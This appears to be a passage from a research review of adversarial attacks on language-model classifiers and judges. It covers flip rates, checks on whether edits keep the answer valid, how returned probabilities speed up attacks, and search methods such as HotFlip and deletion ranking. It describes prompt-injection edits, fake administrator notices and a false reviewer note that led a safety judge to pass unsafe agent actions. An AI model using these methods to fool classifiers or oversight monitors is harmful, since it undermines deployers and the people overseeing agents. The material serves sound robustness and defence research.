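Xu and colleagues grouped correct decisions by the probability the model gave the correct option before the attack. The table shows the share of each group that their search moved to the preselected wrong option.

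| System | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.6% | 77.9% | 45.5% |
| OpenSourceJev | 86.4% | 78.8% | 67.3% |
| Von | 89.0% | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| Plain Qwen | 92.9% | 84.6% | 59.3% |

On all four systems, more confident decisions flipped less often, but the search still flipped 132 of Jev's 290 most confident decisions. In 105 of those 290 cases, it found an edit that gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7. On OpenSourceJev, 144 of the 146 flips among the most confident decisions reached that probability. Flip rates also varied by question type. Among Jev's most confident decisions, the search flipped 6 of 46 on legal arguments and 41 of 51 on tool choice.

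Confidence gave much better protection in the tests of typed decision models as judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude two tests in which even confident verdicts flipped, one that changed an answer's emotional tone and one that added a fake citation to the better answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear. Well-calibrated models, whose probabilities closely match how often they are right, were not less biased.

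The rates probably differ partly because Lukassen and colleagues used cues prepared in advance, while Xu and colleagues searched for an effective addition to each question. The tasks and most of the models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. It does suggest that a 3% flip rate on prepared cues is a poor guide to how well a confident decision will hold up against a determined attacker.

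The much narrower search by Wu and Lim rarely succeeded when the correct action had a clear lead over the attacker's tool. They measured this lead with the original malicious text already in place. The correct action led by more than 0.1 in 497 cases, and the search succeeded in only five of them. Four of those five were among the 29 cases in which the attacker's text made up most of the tool output. The other was among the 468 cases in which the text was embedded in a larger output. All 13 cases with a smaller lead or none ended in success, but in most of them Jev had already chosen the attacker's tool before the search began.

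### When counting flips is enough

When software acts on the most probable option and ignores the probabilities, only label flips can cause harm, so a researcher needs to count only those. A spam filter works this way if it moves every message labelled "spam". The small changes in probability that Wu and Lim found would also be harmless in an agent that always takes the most probable action.

With a confidence gate, the objection supports counting executed errors, which are the wrong answers above the threshold. A flip rate also includes wrong answers that go to a reviewer. Kev-4B and StartLux have almost the same flip rate but very different numbers of executed errors. Counting only executed errors is reasonable if reviewers are accurate, have time to spare and can decide without harmful delays. If they are already busy, an attacker can do harm by sending them correct answers to check.

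A higher loss can cause harm even when the label does not change if a service averages scores or uses them as rewards, because every change in the score then affects the result.

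## Which edits leave the correct answer correct

All of these harms depend on the reference answer still being correct after the edit. For example, a delivery firm might ask a model which city a parcel should go to. The customer's message gives an address in Leeds, so the reference answer is Leeds. Someone then adds the sentence "I moved to York last week." The model now gives Leeds a lower probability, which raises the loss, and it chooses York, which is now the right answer. The loss is higher only because the reference answer is out of date.

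Attack studies therefore constrain their search. Hu and colleagues allow an edit only if a careful human would still give the reference answer and the search stays within its query budget. Software can easily count queries, but deciding what a careful human would answer takes judgement, and the three preprints on Jev handle this differently.

### Why a search favours edits that change the answer

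A search for high loss keeps whichever edits raise the loss most. An edit that changes the correct answer is very effective at this, because an accurate model moves its probability from the old answer to the new one. The search can't distinguish this shift from a real error.

Let q be the share of candidate edits that change the correct answer, b the share of those that flip the model's decision, and a the share of answer-preserving edits that flip it. Then

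share of flips that are not errors = qb / (qb + (1 − q)a).

Suppose only 5% of candidate edits change the correct answer, the model changes its decision to match in 90% of those cases, and answer-preserving edits fool it 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 45 flip the decision because the correct answer changed and 19 because they fooled the model, so about 70% of the apparent successes are not errors. Trying more candidates per question makes a false success more likely. With 24 independent candidates, the chance of at least one false success is about 67%, compared with 37% for a real one.

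As models improve, a larger share of the flips come from edits that changed the correct answer. If answer-preserving edits cause errors only 0.5% of the time, about 90% of the flips are these false successes. An attack that doesn't check whether its edits preserve the answer can therefore make a robust model look fragile.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot and colleagues described an early attack on text classifiers that judged the sentiment of film reviews or whether one sentence follows from another. They reported that people in a human study still classified the edited texts correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks using automatic metrics and human judgements. Most of the attacks fooled the classifiers, but the edited language was often unnatural and the original label did not properly hold. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples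 in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues also used human judges to re-evaluate synonym attacks.

### How each kind of edit can change the answer

Character edits add, delete or replace letters. Most of them produce misspellings that a reader can still understand, but a one-letter edit can also produce a different word, as when "The brake is now safe to use" becomes "The brake is not safe to use". Hu and colleagues forbid character edits to digits and to words that the question relies on, which prevents some of these changes in meaning.

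Synonym edits replace words one at a time, and few synonyms match in every sense. A reviewer who calls a recipe "simple" is probably praising it. Changing the word to "simplistic" turns the remark into a complaint, so a sentiment model should change its answer.

A paraphrase rearranges a whole sentence, which can shift the scope of a word. For example, changing "Only members can cancel online" to "Members can only cancel online" rules out members cancelling by phone, which the original wording allows.

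Added background doesn't change the original text, but the new facts can be relevant to the question, as the move to York is. A flawed argument is supposed to add only bad reasoning, but it changes the correct answer if it also adds a relevant fact or becomes part of the message the model has to interpret. For example, when the question is what a customer wants, a sentence in her own message about what she really means is hard to dismiss as someone else's bad reasoning.

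Reordering options or evidence usually leaves the correct answer correct. But an option such as "both of the above" changes meaning when it moves, and the order of evidence matters when a later statement corrects an earlier one, for example when one message sets a meeting for Tuesday and the next moves it to Thursday. Hu and colleagues reorder evidence only in the 50 questions with computed answers, which require combining several facts.

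An added option that differs from the correct one in a single detail may also be correct, even though it was meant to be wrong. If the right answer is "6 pm", adding "18:00" gives the model two correct choices, but picking "18:00" counts as an error.

### Reviewing edits after the search

A language model wrote most of the edits. Hu and colleagues told it to preserve the answer but did not check during the search whether it had. They reviewed the variants afterwards. A variant is the edited request that the search returned for one question and one method.

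DeepSeek Flash, which had also proposed most of the edits, voted three times on whether the reference answer was still correct. Because this check was lenient, every variant that fooled at least one tested model then went through a stricter check, which also rejected variants that inserted text into the passage the question was about. These rejections counted only if GPT-6.1, a model from another company, also rejected the variant. A separate rule removed added answer options that repeated the correct one.

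The review kept 5,586 of 7,802 variants. The lenient check removed 890, the strict check 1,191 and the rule on repeated options 135. The table shows the attack success rate on Jev before and after the review.

| Edit | Variants kept | Success before review | Success after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 73.4% | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 69.5% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase | 92.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
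| Added background | 43.0% | 75.9% | 67.4% |
| Someone else's opinion | 67.4% | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Flawed argument | 69.3% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Command to ignore the task | 69.3% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Fake administrator notice | 89.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Command in an option's description | 96.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Reordered options | 100% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Reordered evidence | 100% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
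| Near-miss options | 18.8% | 38.4% | 8.3% |
| All | 71.6% | 55.1% | 46.3% |

The selection effect is clearest for near-miss options. Without the review, they would look like a moderately strong attack, but nearly all of their apparent successes came from variants rejected in the review. The review also cut the success rate of synonyms by two-thirds.

The review removed almost a third of the flawed arguments, but their success rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points because the rejected arguments had flipped Jev's output about as often as the accepted ones. A small drop in success rate therefore doesn't mean that most variants were sound.

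The 46.3% success rate after review leaves out the rejected variants. If they count as failed attacks, the overall rate is 32.3%, compared with 55.1% before review, so the review rejected roughly two in five apparent successes. The 32.3% is the better estimate of how often this particular search delivers a usable edit. It probably understates Jev's weakness, since a search that could recognise invalid edits would have kept looking for valid ones. The 46.3% may overstate that weakness, because it leaves out the questions on which the search ended with an invalid edit, and valid edits may be harder to find for those questions.

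### How far the reviewers can be trusted

Hu and colleagues checked their reviewers against 52 variants that another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, had labelled one by one. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means that two judges agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

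| Reviewer | Agreement with Claude | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient check | 75.0% | 0.14 |
| Strict check | 74.0% | 0.41 |
| Single GPT-6.1 vote | 69.2% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 confirmation of a rejection | 65.2% | 0.38 |

The lenient check has the highest plain agreement but the lowest kappa, at 0.14. That kappa implies a chance agreement of about 71%, which happens when both judges approve most items. The other kappas are modest too.

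The sample probably contains harder cases than average, because all 52 variants came from attacks that had succeeded and passed the first review. But the same labels were also used to tune the strict reviewer's instructions, so agreement on new variants could be lower. The comparison is with another language model, so it doesn't show how often people would agree.

The review design also lets some errors through. GPT-6.1 could overturn a rejection but did not check the variants that the strict reviewer approved, so any invalid variant among them still counted as a success. A variant that fooled no model had only the lenient check, and if its answer had changed, it still counted as a failed attack and lowered the success rate.

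These errors matter most for weak attacks. Out of every 100 synonym attacks, about 27 flipped Jev before the review, and about 6 of those flips remained after it. A review that caught 77% of the false successes would leave the same number even if no valid synonym had flipped Jev, so the 9.1% could consist largely of review errors. For flawed arguments, about 53 of 80 flips remained. The review would have to have missed two-thirds of the false successes for all of those to be errors.

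The overall result is less sensitive. Excluding a quarter of the remaining successes as invalid would lower the success rate from 46.3% to about 39%. That is still far above the noise floor, and arguments and commands would still be much stronger than small wording changes.

### Checking each edit before the query

Xu and colleagues check every addition before passing it to the attacked model. A language model writes a background sentence, and a separate call to the same model judges whether the edit is valid. The checker receives the original text, the edited text, the question, the options and the correct answer, but not the wrong option the attacker is targeting or the changes in probability. The search discards rejected additions, so later edits can't build on them.

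This removes much of the selection effect, but the search can still select for the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepts a sentence that changes the correct answer, that sentence has a good chance of changing the model's output and counting as a success. The final successes therefore need a separate check.

Xu and colleagues gave three human annotators 250 successful additions, mixed with 100 that had passed the checker but failed to produce the target answer. The annotators did not know the target answer, the model's answer or which group an addition came from. For each addition, they judged whether it read naturally, whether the original answer was still the only correct one and whether it contained decisive evidence for a different answer. A majority approved 229 of the 250 successes (91.6%) and 93 of the 100 failures (93.0%).

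The similar approval rates are good evidence that the checker worked. If the search had been collecting invalid edits that the checker missed, people would have rejected the successful edits more often than the failed ones. The comparison can't rule out a small difference, because the 95% interval for the failed edits' approval rate runs from 86.3% to 96.6%.

The annotators also agreed with one another fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two judges, was between 0.72 and 0.79 on the three questions, which shows that people can apply the constraint consistently to short background sentences. These values can't be compared directly with those for Hu and colleagues' reviewers, which measure how well language models agree with Claude on a different set of edits.

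If the approval rate for Jev matches that of the whole sample, removing the rejected successes would lower its targeted success rate from 61.4% to about 56%. The human check is less certain on specialist questions, such as the graduate-level science or legal arguments in some of the datasets, because a judge may need expert knowledge to see that a new fact matters.

### Banning words that name the subject

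Liu and colleagues replace a judge with a rule that suffixes may not contain words that name the subject of the question. If the question is whether a news story is about sports, the banned words include "sport", "team" and "league". They argue that such a suffix can't add or remove a mention of the subject, so the correct answer stays the same. The rule takes little effort to apply and doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

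Whether adding a suffix can change the correct answer depends on the question. One task asks whether an email mentions a machine learning course, and the attack is meant to turn a correct "yes" into "no". Text added at the end can't remove a mention that is already there, so "yes" remains correct whatever words the suffix contains.

Other questions depend on the meaning of the whole text. Suppose a shop asks whether a customer wants a refund, and she has written "I'd like my money back for the kettle." Adding "On second thoughts, I'll keep it" changes the right answer from "yes" to "no", but a ban on subject words would allow the addition because it contains neither "refund" nor "money".

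Liu and colleagues accept that the rule has limits. They left film reviews out of their totals because added text can change a review's sentiment, although their search had flipped 13 of 20 decisions on the reviews. They also excluded 320 tests of planted text on emails, because the added argument could itself count as a mention of a course.

Two of the nine datasets in their main results also raise doubts. In one, each document is a single question of about 15 tokens, and the developer asks whether "this question" is about a person. The suffix found for that dataset is 12 tokens long and phrased partly as a question, so it's less clear which question the developer means. In the other, the developer asks whether the main topic of a forum post is space or astronomy, and the suffix uses no banned words but describes the post as being about something else. If the post is about space, a careful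 reader would probably ignore the false description, so the reference answer would still hold, but not because of the word ban.

These doubts don't change the overall result. One suffix per dataset flipped 43% of the 264 documents that Liu and colleagues had kept out of the search. Without the two doubtful datasets, the figure is 41%. The remaining datasets include court decisions and full scientific papers, in which the suffix makes up about 0.5% of the text and could hardly change the subject.

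How readily a reader discounts a claim also depends on who seems to have made it. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had Jev judge whether records of AI agents' actions were safe. The most effective suffix was a false note inside a tool's output, stating that a reviewer had found no harm. It changed 9 of 30 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". The note did not change the agents' actions, so "unsafe" was still correct. But a human judge who believed a colleague wrote the note might reasonably defer to it. Asking what a careful human would answer is therefore a clear test only if the human knows which parts of the text outsiders could have written.

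### Errors in the reference answers

Even a perfect check on the edits can't fix a reference answer that was wrong before the edits were made. The risk of a wrong reference answer is greatest when the answer comes from the attacked model, as with the 586 answers that Hu and colleagues took from Jev.

Suppose a message belongs with the billing team, but Jev consistently sends it to technical support. The benchmark then records "technical support" as the correct answer. If an edit leads Jev to choose billing, the benchmark counts this as a successful attack, even though the edit corrected Jev's mistake. Reviewers may not catch this, because they are asked whether the reference answer still holds after the edit and would have to notice that it was wrong from the start.

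Language models audited these labels and found few errors, but they may share some of Jev's mistakes, so the true number of errors could be higher. If one in twenty of the 586 remaining answers (about 29) were wrong, and every attack on those questions counted as a success, they would account for only about four percentage points of the 46.3%.

### Edits that change the odds but not the answer

If the reference answer is still correct after an edit, the model makes an error when it switches to a different answer. A higher loss without a switch may not be an error, because the new text can make the correct answer less certain without making it wrong.

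Suppose the customer in Leeds had written "I often stay with my sister in York" and had not mentioned moving. The parcel should still go to Leeds, but a careful reader might be slightly less sure. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(sentence, if Leeds is right) / P(sentence, if York is right).

If a well-calibrated model gave Leeds a probability of 0.90 and York 0.10, the odds were 9 to 1. If the customer is three times as likely to write the sentence when York is right, the model should lower the odds to 3 to 1 and the probability of Leeds to 0.75, which raises its loss on Leeds from 0.11 to 0.29.

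Xu and colleagues had a language model write the added sentences and told it to make the wrong option more plausible to a reader. Their checker allowed circumstantial evidence. In a murder mystery, a new detail about a second suspect is a reason to lower the probability of the first, even if the first is still clearly guilty, so part of the shift in probability on such questions may be justified. That reasoning doesn't apply when the answer follows from a definition, as in the climate ethics question, because a background sentence is no evidence about what a term means.

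Measuring loss therefore requires a stricter constraint than counting flips does, namely that the edit carries no information about the answer. Misspellings, faithful paraphrases and harmless reordering can meet this constraint, but added background often can't. The human annotators judged only whether each addition changed the correct answer, not how sure a reader should be afterwards. Their approval supports the flip rates Xu and colleagues report, but it doesn't show how much of the accompanying rise in loss was a mistake.

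## Why probabilities help an attacker more than labels

An attacker whose edits have all failed to flip the model's label needs to know which edit came closest. The attacker can learn this from returned probabilities but not from labels alone.

### The plateau before the first flip

Suppose a model sorts support tickets and gives the correct option a probability of 0.97. An attacker tries four edits, and none changes the decision.

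| Edit | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Margin | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | correct |
| B | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.88 | correct |
| C | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.56 | correct |
| D | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.20 | correct |

An attacker who sees the probabilities will build on edit D, while one who sees only labels gets the same label for all four edits and can only pick one at random. This is a plateau, where the label stays the same until some edit flips the decision.

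The plateau matters most when a flip takes several steps. Suppose a flip takes three helpful sentences, and one in ten proposed sentences is helpful. With probabilities, the attacker can recognise each helpful sentence separately, and needs about ten proposals to find each one, or 30 in total. With labels alone, the attacker learns nothing until all three are in place, and only one in 1,000 combinations of three sentences is made up entirely of helpful ones. But if a single helpful sentence is enough, the attacker needs about ten proposals either way.

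Real searches can spend a long time on the plateau. Liu and colleagues started their searches on nine datasets from a text that flipped none of the decisions by itself. The successful searches took a median of 1,380 queries, and the label stayed the same for nearly all of them. When Jev judged records of AI agents' actions, searches on two benchmarks flipped only 1 and 3 of 20 "unsafe" verdicts. Yet the best suffixes lowered the safety score by 0.42 and 0.49, about half the distance to the threshold for a "safe" verdict, and an attacker who saw only the labels would have missed most of that progress.

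### Choosing which edits to build on

Xu and colleagues measured how much probabilities help when the rest of the search stays the same. Their search keeps every background sentence that passes the validity check and the probabilities Jev returned. All 16 proposals in the first round start from the original text. In each of up to three later rounds, four proposals start from the original text and twelve add a sentence to an earlier edit, called the parent.

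They compared two ways of choosing parents on the same 140 correct Jev decisions, 20 from each of seven datasets. One version favoured parents with a high target log margin. The other used only a success signal, which was 1 if Jev chose the target and 0 otherwise. In both versions, the language model that wrote the sentences was given no numbers from earlier queries.

The margin version divides 90% of the selection probability among the stored edits in proportion to the target's probability divided by that of its strongest rival (the exponential of the log margin). It divides the other 10% equally. If A to D were the only stored edits and the target were the strongest wrong option, D would be the parent for 62% of these proposals and A for 4%. With the success signal, each of the four would be the parent for 25%.

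A decision counts as a success at its first targeted flip, so only the parents chosen before that flip affect the result. Before the flip, the success signal is 0 for every parent and gives no basis for choosing among them, so the experiment compares choosing parents by margin with choosing them at random.

| Evaluations allowed | Success with margin | Success with binary signal | Difference in points | 95% interval |
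|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38.6% | 37.9% | 0.7 | 0.0 to 2.1 |
| 32 | 50.0% | 47.9% | 2.1 | 0.0 to 5.0 |
| 48 | 55.7% | 52.1% | 3.6 | 0.0 to 7.9 |
| 64 | 63.6% | 56.4% | 7.1 | 2.1 to 12.9 |

At 64 evaluations, the margin version had succeeded on 89 decisions and the binary version on 79. The gap grew with the budget, as expected from the plateau argument. At 16 evaluations they differed by only one decision, because nearly all the edits tested by then started from the original text, so the search had no parent to choose for them.

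Xu and colleagues also tested a version that chose parents by margin and showed the writing model the earlier probabilities. It succeeded on 86 decisions, three fewer than when the probabilities were hidden. That difference is too small to show that revealing them did harm, but there was no observed gain. The benefit came from choosing better parents.

The experiment probably understates how much probabilities help an attacker. Both versions used the original probabilities to pick their target, but an attacker who sees only labels would have to guess the target. The interval covers only variation from the choice of decisions, not from rerunning the same searches with different random choices.

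### A bound on the number of queries

Information theory offers a more general account of why detailed replies save queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as an attempt to learn a hidden property T from a model's replies. They measure what one reply reveals by the mutual information I, the average reduction in uncertainty about T, in bits. A reply that reveals the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. For an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε, their bound on the number of queries N is

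N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

Doubling the information in each reply halves the minimum number of queries. Reducing the accepted failure rate from 10% to 1% only doubles it.

The argument assumes that T stays fixed during the attack, that the randomness in each reply is independent, and that no query can reveal more than I bits. The attacker may choose each query based on earlier replies.

The bound can't hold exactly as stated. If T is a fair coin toss and one reply reveals it, I is 1 and one query is enough, but for ε = 1% the formula requires at least 6.6. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to missing information. For a fair coin, that inequality gives only

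N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

For ε = 1%, the numerator is 0.92 instead of 6.6. The number of queries still scales as 1/I, but the factor log₂(1/ε) does not follow. That factor fits noisy signals, where an attacker must gather evidence from many replies to become more certain. The formula is therefore better read as a scaling law for such signals than as a strict minimum.

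An attacker learns little from a label that most edits leave unchanged. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate edits flips a decision. Identifying that edit takes about ten bits of information. If the attacker tests one at random, the label has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing and provides at most 0.011 bits, so the search takes hundreds of queries. A probability reported to two decimal places has 101 possible values and could provide up to 6.7 bits, although much of that may be noise or unrelated to which edit works.

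Kaneko and Baldwin also counted the queries needed for three kinds of attack on seven text-generating language models. The attacks needed about a thousand queries with only the answer text, about a hundred with the answer's token scores as well, and a few dozen with the model's full written reasoning. For attacks that adapted to the model's replies, the number of queries fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/I. An attack that only rephrased its request gained nothing from the token scores because it did not use them.

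The tenfold saving from token scores does not carry over to the experiment on Jev, where the margin version needed about 48 evaluations to reach the success rate that the binary version reached at 64, or about a quarter fewer. One likely reason is that the writing model already had the question and the target, so many of its first proposals worked without any feedback.

### Getting a graded signal from comparisons

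Some providers return only a model's text. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) recovered a graded signal from such models by asking them to compare two inputs.

The simplest approach, asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, failed. An open Qwen model mostly answered 0, 5 or 95 while a search gradually changed a picture of a dog, so small improvements didn't show up in its answers.

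Comparisons worked better. The attacker makes a small random change to the current picture, shows the model both versions and asks which is less likely to contain a dog. If the model picks the new version, the attacker keeps it and repeats the process. Each answer is only a label, but it shows whether the last change helped, even while the model still recognises the dog in both pictures.

Zhang and colleagues checked these answers against the Qwen model's internal scores. The model wrongly preferred the new picture only when the two scores were close. More often it rejected a change that would have helped, which slows the search but does not misdirect it.

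They then attacked 57 pictures with up to 1,000 queries each, using either comparisons or log-probabilities to decide which changes to keep.

| Model | Success with comparisons | Success with log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% |

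Log-probabilities gave a higher success rate than comparisons on five of the six models, often by a wide margin. Comparisons did better on the largest Llama model. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first picture, whatever the order, so its comparisons were useless.

The advantage of probabilities also disappeared when Zhang and colleagues edited text instead of pictures. In 56 tests of malicious instructions planted in documents, attacks using comparisons succeeded in 87.5% of cases on GPT-4o mini and 75.0% on GPT-4o, while attacks using log-probabilities succeeded in 85.7% and 76.8%. On Llama-3.1-70B, comparisons did better, at 75.0% versus 61.4%.

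An attacker could try the same method on a typed decision model by putting two versions of a text in one request and asking which better fits the wrong answer. The three preprints on Jev did not test this. The method requires a model that accepts new questions, so it would not work on a classifier trained for a single task.

### Hiding or rounding the probabilities

A provider could stop returning probabilities, which would make adversarial edits harder to find, both for attackers and for researchers testing the model. The model would be no more robust, because every edit that flips a decision would still flip it.

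Withholding probabilities would remove much of what customers use these models for. A service couldn't use a confidence gate to hold back uncertain decisions, so it would act on every flipped decision. A Score question would lose its probability-weighted average, and a developer training a chatbot would learn which response is better but not by how much.

A provider could instead let each customer set a confidence threshold, then return only the label and whether the confidence reached that threshold. Customers could still gate decisions on confidence, and attackers would see much less. But an attacker would still see when an edit pushed the confidence in a correct answer below the threshold, which would show progress before the label changed.

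Rounding the probabilities keeps more of the information for both customers and attackers. Rounded to one decimal place, the correct option's probabilities after edits A to D become 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which preserves their order. Rounding to the nearest half gives 1.0 for A, B and C and 0.5 for D. This hides most of the differences but also prevents customers from setting a threshold at 0.8.

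Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities Jev returned for identical requests had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails. This noise already hides almost all the detail that rounding to two decimal places would remove.

The noise also lets an attacker recover some of the information lost to coarser rounding by repeating requests. Suppose two edits leave the correct option at 0.91 and 0.93 on average, and the replies follow a bell curve around those values with a standard deviation of 0.035. After rounding to one decimal place, the reply is 1.0 about 13% of the time for the first edit and 28% for the second. About 100 calls per edit would usually show which edit leaves the lower probability, compared with about 50 without rounding. If identical requests always returned the same probability, repeating them would reveal nothing more.

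Repeated calls can recover a signal from labels too, but only if the labels vary. A language model used as a judge may sample its verdict from its probabilities. The share of "A" verdicts then estimates the probability of "A". If that probability is 0.9, 100 calls give a standard error of 0.03. Hu and colleagues measured a low noise floor for Jev, so repeated calls to it would help mainly with edits that have brought the decision close to flipping.

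An attacker who cannot see the target's probabilities can search on an open surrogate model, which provides all of its own, and send only the finished edit to the target. Xu and colleagues tested this with edits optimised on OpenSourceJev, Von and the plain Qwen scorer. With one edit per question and no search on Jev, they moved between 24.2% and 25.2% of Jev's correct decisions to the chosen wrong option. A single sentence written for the target without search did so in 16.9% of cases, on a somewhat different set of questions. Transfer is much weaker than a direct search, but hiding Jev's probabilities would not prevent it.

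Attackers can also combine a surrogate with comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did this against Claude Opus 4 through Anthropic's interface, which returns no log-probabilities. Images they prepared on open image models fooled Claude in 31.6% of cases, and refining them with comparisons raised this to 64.9%.

Hiding probabilities inside one application offers little protection if the attacker can query the same model elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found a suffix for each of nine questions and tried it on the other eight. Without further search, the suffixes flipped 18% of the documents on average. One suffix flipped at least 90% of the documents for five of the other questions.

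Some researchers propose changing the returned probabilities instead of removing them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a classifier's probabilities to misdirect an attacker's search while keeping predictions correct and scores usable. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also targets searches that use scores, including those that adapt to a defence. Such methods could keep scores more useful to customers than coarse rounding does. But if the labels stay the same, these methods do nothing against an attacker who uses only labels or reuses edits found on a surrogate model.

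Extra queries are also cheap. Liu and colleagues paid about $0.10 for a 2,000-query search on an email, and it took around two minutes. If hiding the probabilities made the search ten times longer, it would still cost only about a dollar and take around 20 minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers instead look for long runs of similar requests. Customers could then still see the probabilities, but a company that classifies thousands of near-identical forms could be mistaken for an attacker.

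## How candidate edits are proposed and searched

Even a short text allows far more edits than an attacker can test. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions of a text with W words and T possible replacements for each word. For 20 words with 10 replacements each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰ versions. The searches on Jev ran about 2,000 queries in two minutes. At that speed, testing every version would take more than a trillion years.

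An attacker has to decide which words to change, where to get the new text, and which of the tested edits to build on.

### Deletion importance

Many attacks on text classifiers start by removing each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct answer falls:

importance(w) = p(y | text) − p(y | text without w).

Suppose a model gives the review "The soup was cold but the staff were wonderful" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". Without "wonderful" the probability is 0.35, so the word's importance is 0.55. Without "soup" the probability is 0.89, so that word's importance is 0.01. The attacker will try to replace "wonderful" first. The ranking takes one query per word, plus one for the unedited text.

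TextFooler (Jin and colleagues, 2020), a widely used attack, gives extra weight to words whose removal flips the label. For these words, it adds the fall in the correct label's probability and the rise in the new label's. For example, removing "wonderful" lowers "positive" from 0.90 to 0.35 and raises "negative" from 0.10 to 0.65, so its importance is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ranking but prints the second difference with the opposite sign. This is probably a misprint, since with two labels the differences would cancel and the most important words would score zero.

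Deletion importance measures how much the model relies on a word, not how much damage a replacement can do. The model may rely heavily on "wonderful" even if no synonym lowers the probability of the correct output. The PWWS attack accounts for this by multiplying each word's importance by the effect of its best replacement, but it must query the model with every word's replacements before it can rank the words.

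The measure also underrates words that duplicate each other's evidence. If a review calls the staff both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word leaves the other in place, so both look unimportant, although changing both might flip the label.

Yoo and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by also visiting the words in random order. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, taking replacements from either WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by sense, or HowNet, which describes words by small units of meaning. With HowNet, the attack succeeded on 91.9% of reviews when it visited words in order of deletion importance and on 72.3% when it visited them in random order. With WordNet, the rates were almost equal, at 54.3% and 53.9%. Random order needed half as many queries in that case, but it changed 11.2% of the words, compared with 9.4%.

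### Estimating swaps from gradients

An attacker who has the model's weights can estimate the effect of every possible token swap without testing each one. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let e(a) be the embedding of the current token at position i, e(b) that of a possible replacement, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

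change in loss ≈ (e(b) − e(a)) · gᵢ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the embeddings differ by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimated change is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. HotFlip ranks swaps in this way.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the attacker about six million estimates, one for each possible single-token substitution.

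The estimates are rough because they assume that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from one embedding to the other. Suppose moving the embedding a distance d in some direction changes the loss by 2d − 2d². The initial slope is 2, so the estimate is 2d. For a token at a distance of 0.3, the estimate is 0.6 and the true change is 0.42, while for a token at a distance of 1, the estimate is 2 and the true change is zero. A search that relied only on the estimates would choose the second token, even though swapping it in doesn't raise the loss.

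Attackers use the gradient to estimate how much each swap would raise the loss, then shortlist the most promising swaps, for example the top 100. They run the model on each edited text and keep the one with the highest actual loss. Testing removes swaps whose estimates were too high, but it can't recover good swaps whose estimates were too low to make the shortlist. Both steps have to be repeated after every accepted edit, since the gradient changes with the text.

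Gradients can rank the words to change as well as the swaps to make. Yoo and colleagues ranked words by the size of the gradient at each one. Ranking by deletion gave an equal or higher success rate in more than half of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source, and the gradient was never ahead by more than three percentage points, so an attacker without the weights gives up little success at this step. The gradient does save queries. On BERT and Yelp with WordNet, successful attacks took an average of 94 queries with the gradient and 238 with deletion.

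### Sources of new text

The simplest source of replacements is a list of synonyms, which can come from WordNet, HowNet, or a word's nearest neighbours among word embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences, so attackers use embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms close and push opposites apart. Filters then remove replacements that are the wrong part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

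The choice of substitute word list can matter more than the choice of search algorithm. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews, using the same search algorithm with different lists. The attack succeeded on 21.8% of reviews when the substitutes were embedding neighbours, 65.8% when they came from WordNet and 81.2% when they came from HowNet. A looser list also contains more words that change the correct answer, so the higher success rate doesn't make HowNet a better source.

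Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, drew their edits from mistakes in essays by learners of English. They collected the articles, prepositions and linking words that learners confuse, and added wrong verb forms, poor word choices and misplaced adverbs. Attacking a model with these edits measures how badly it could handle the kind of mistakes people really make.

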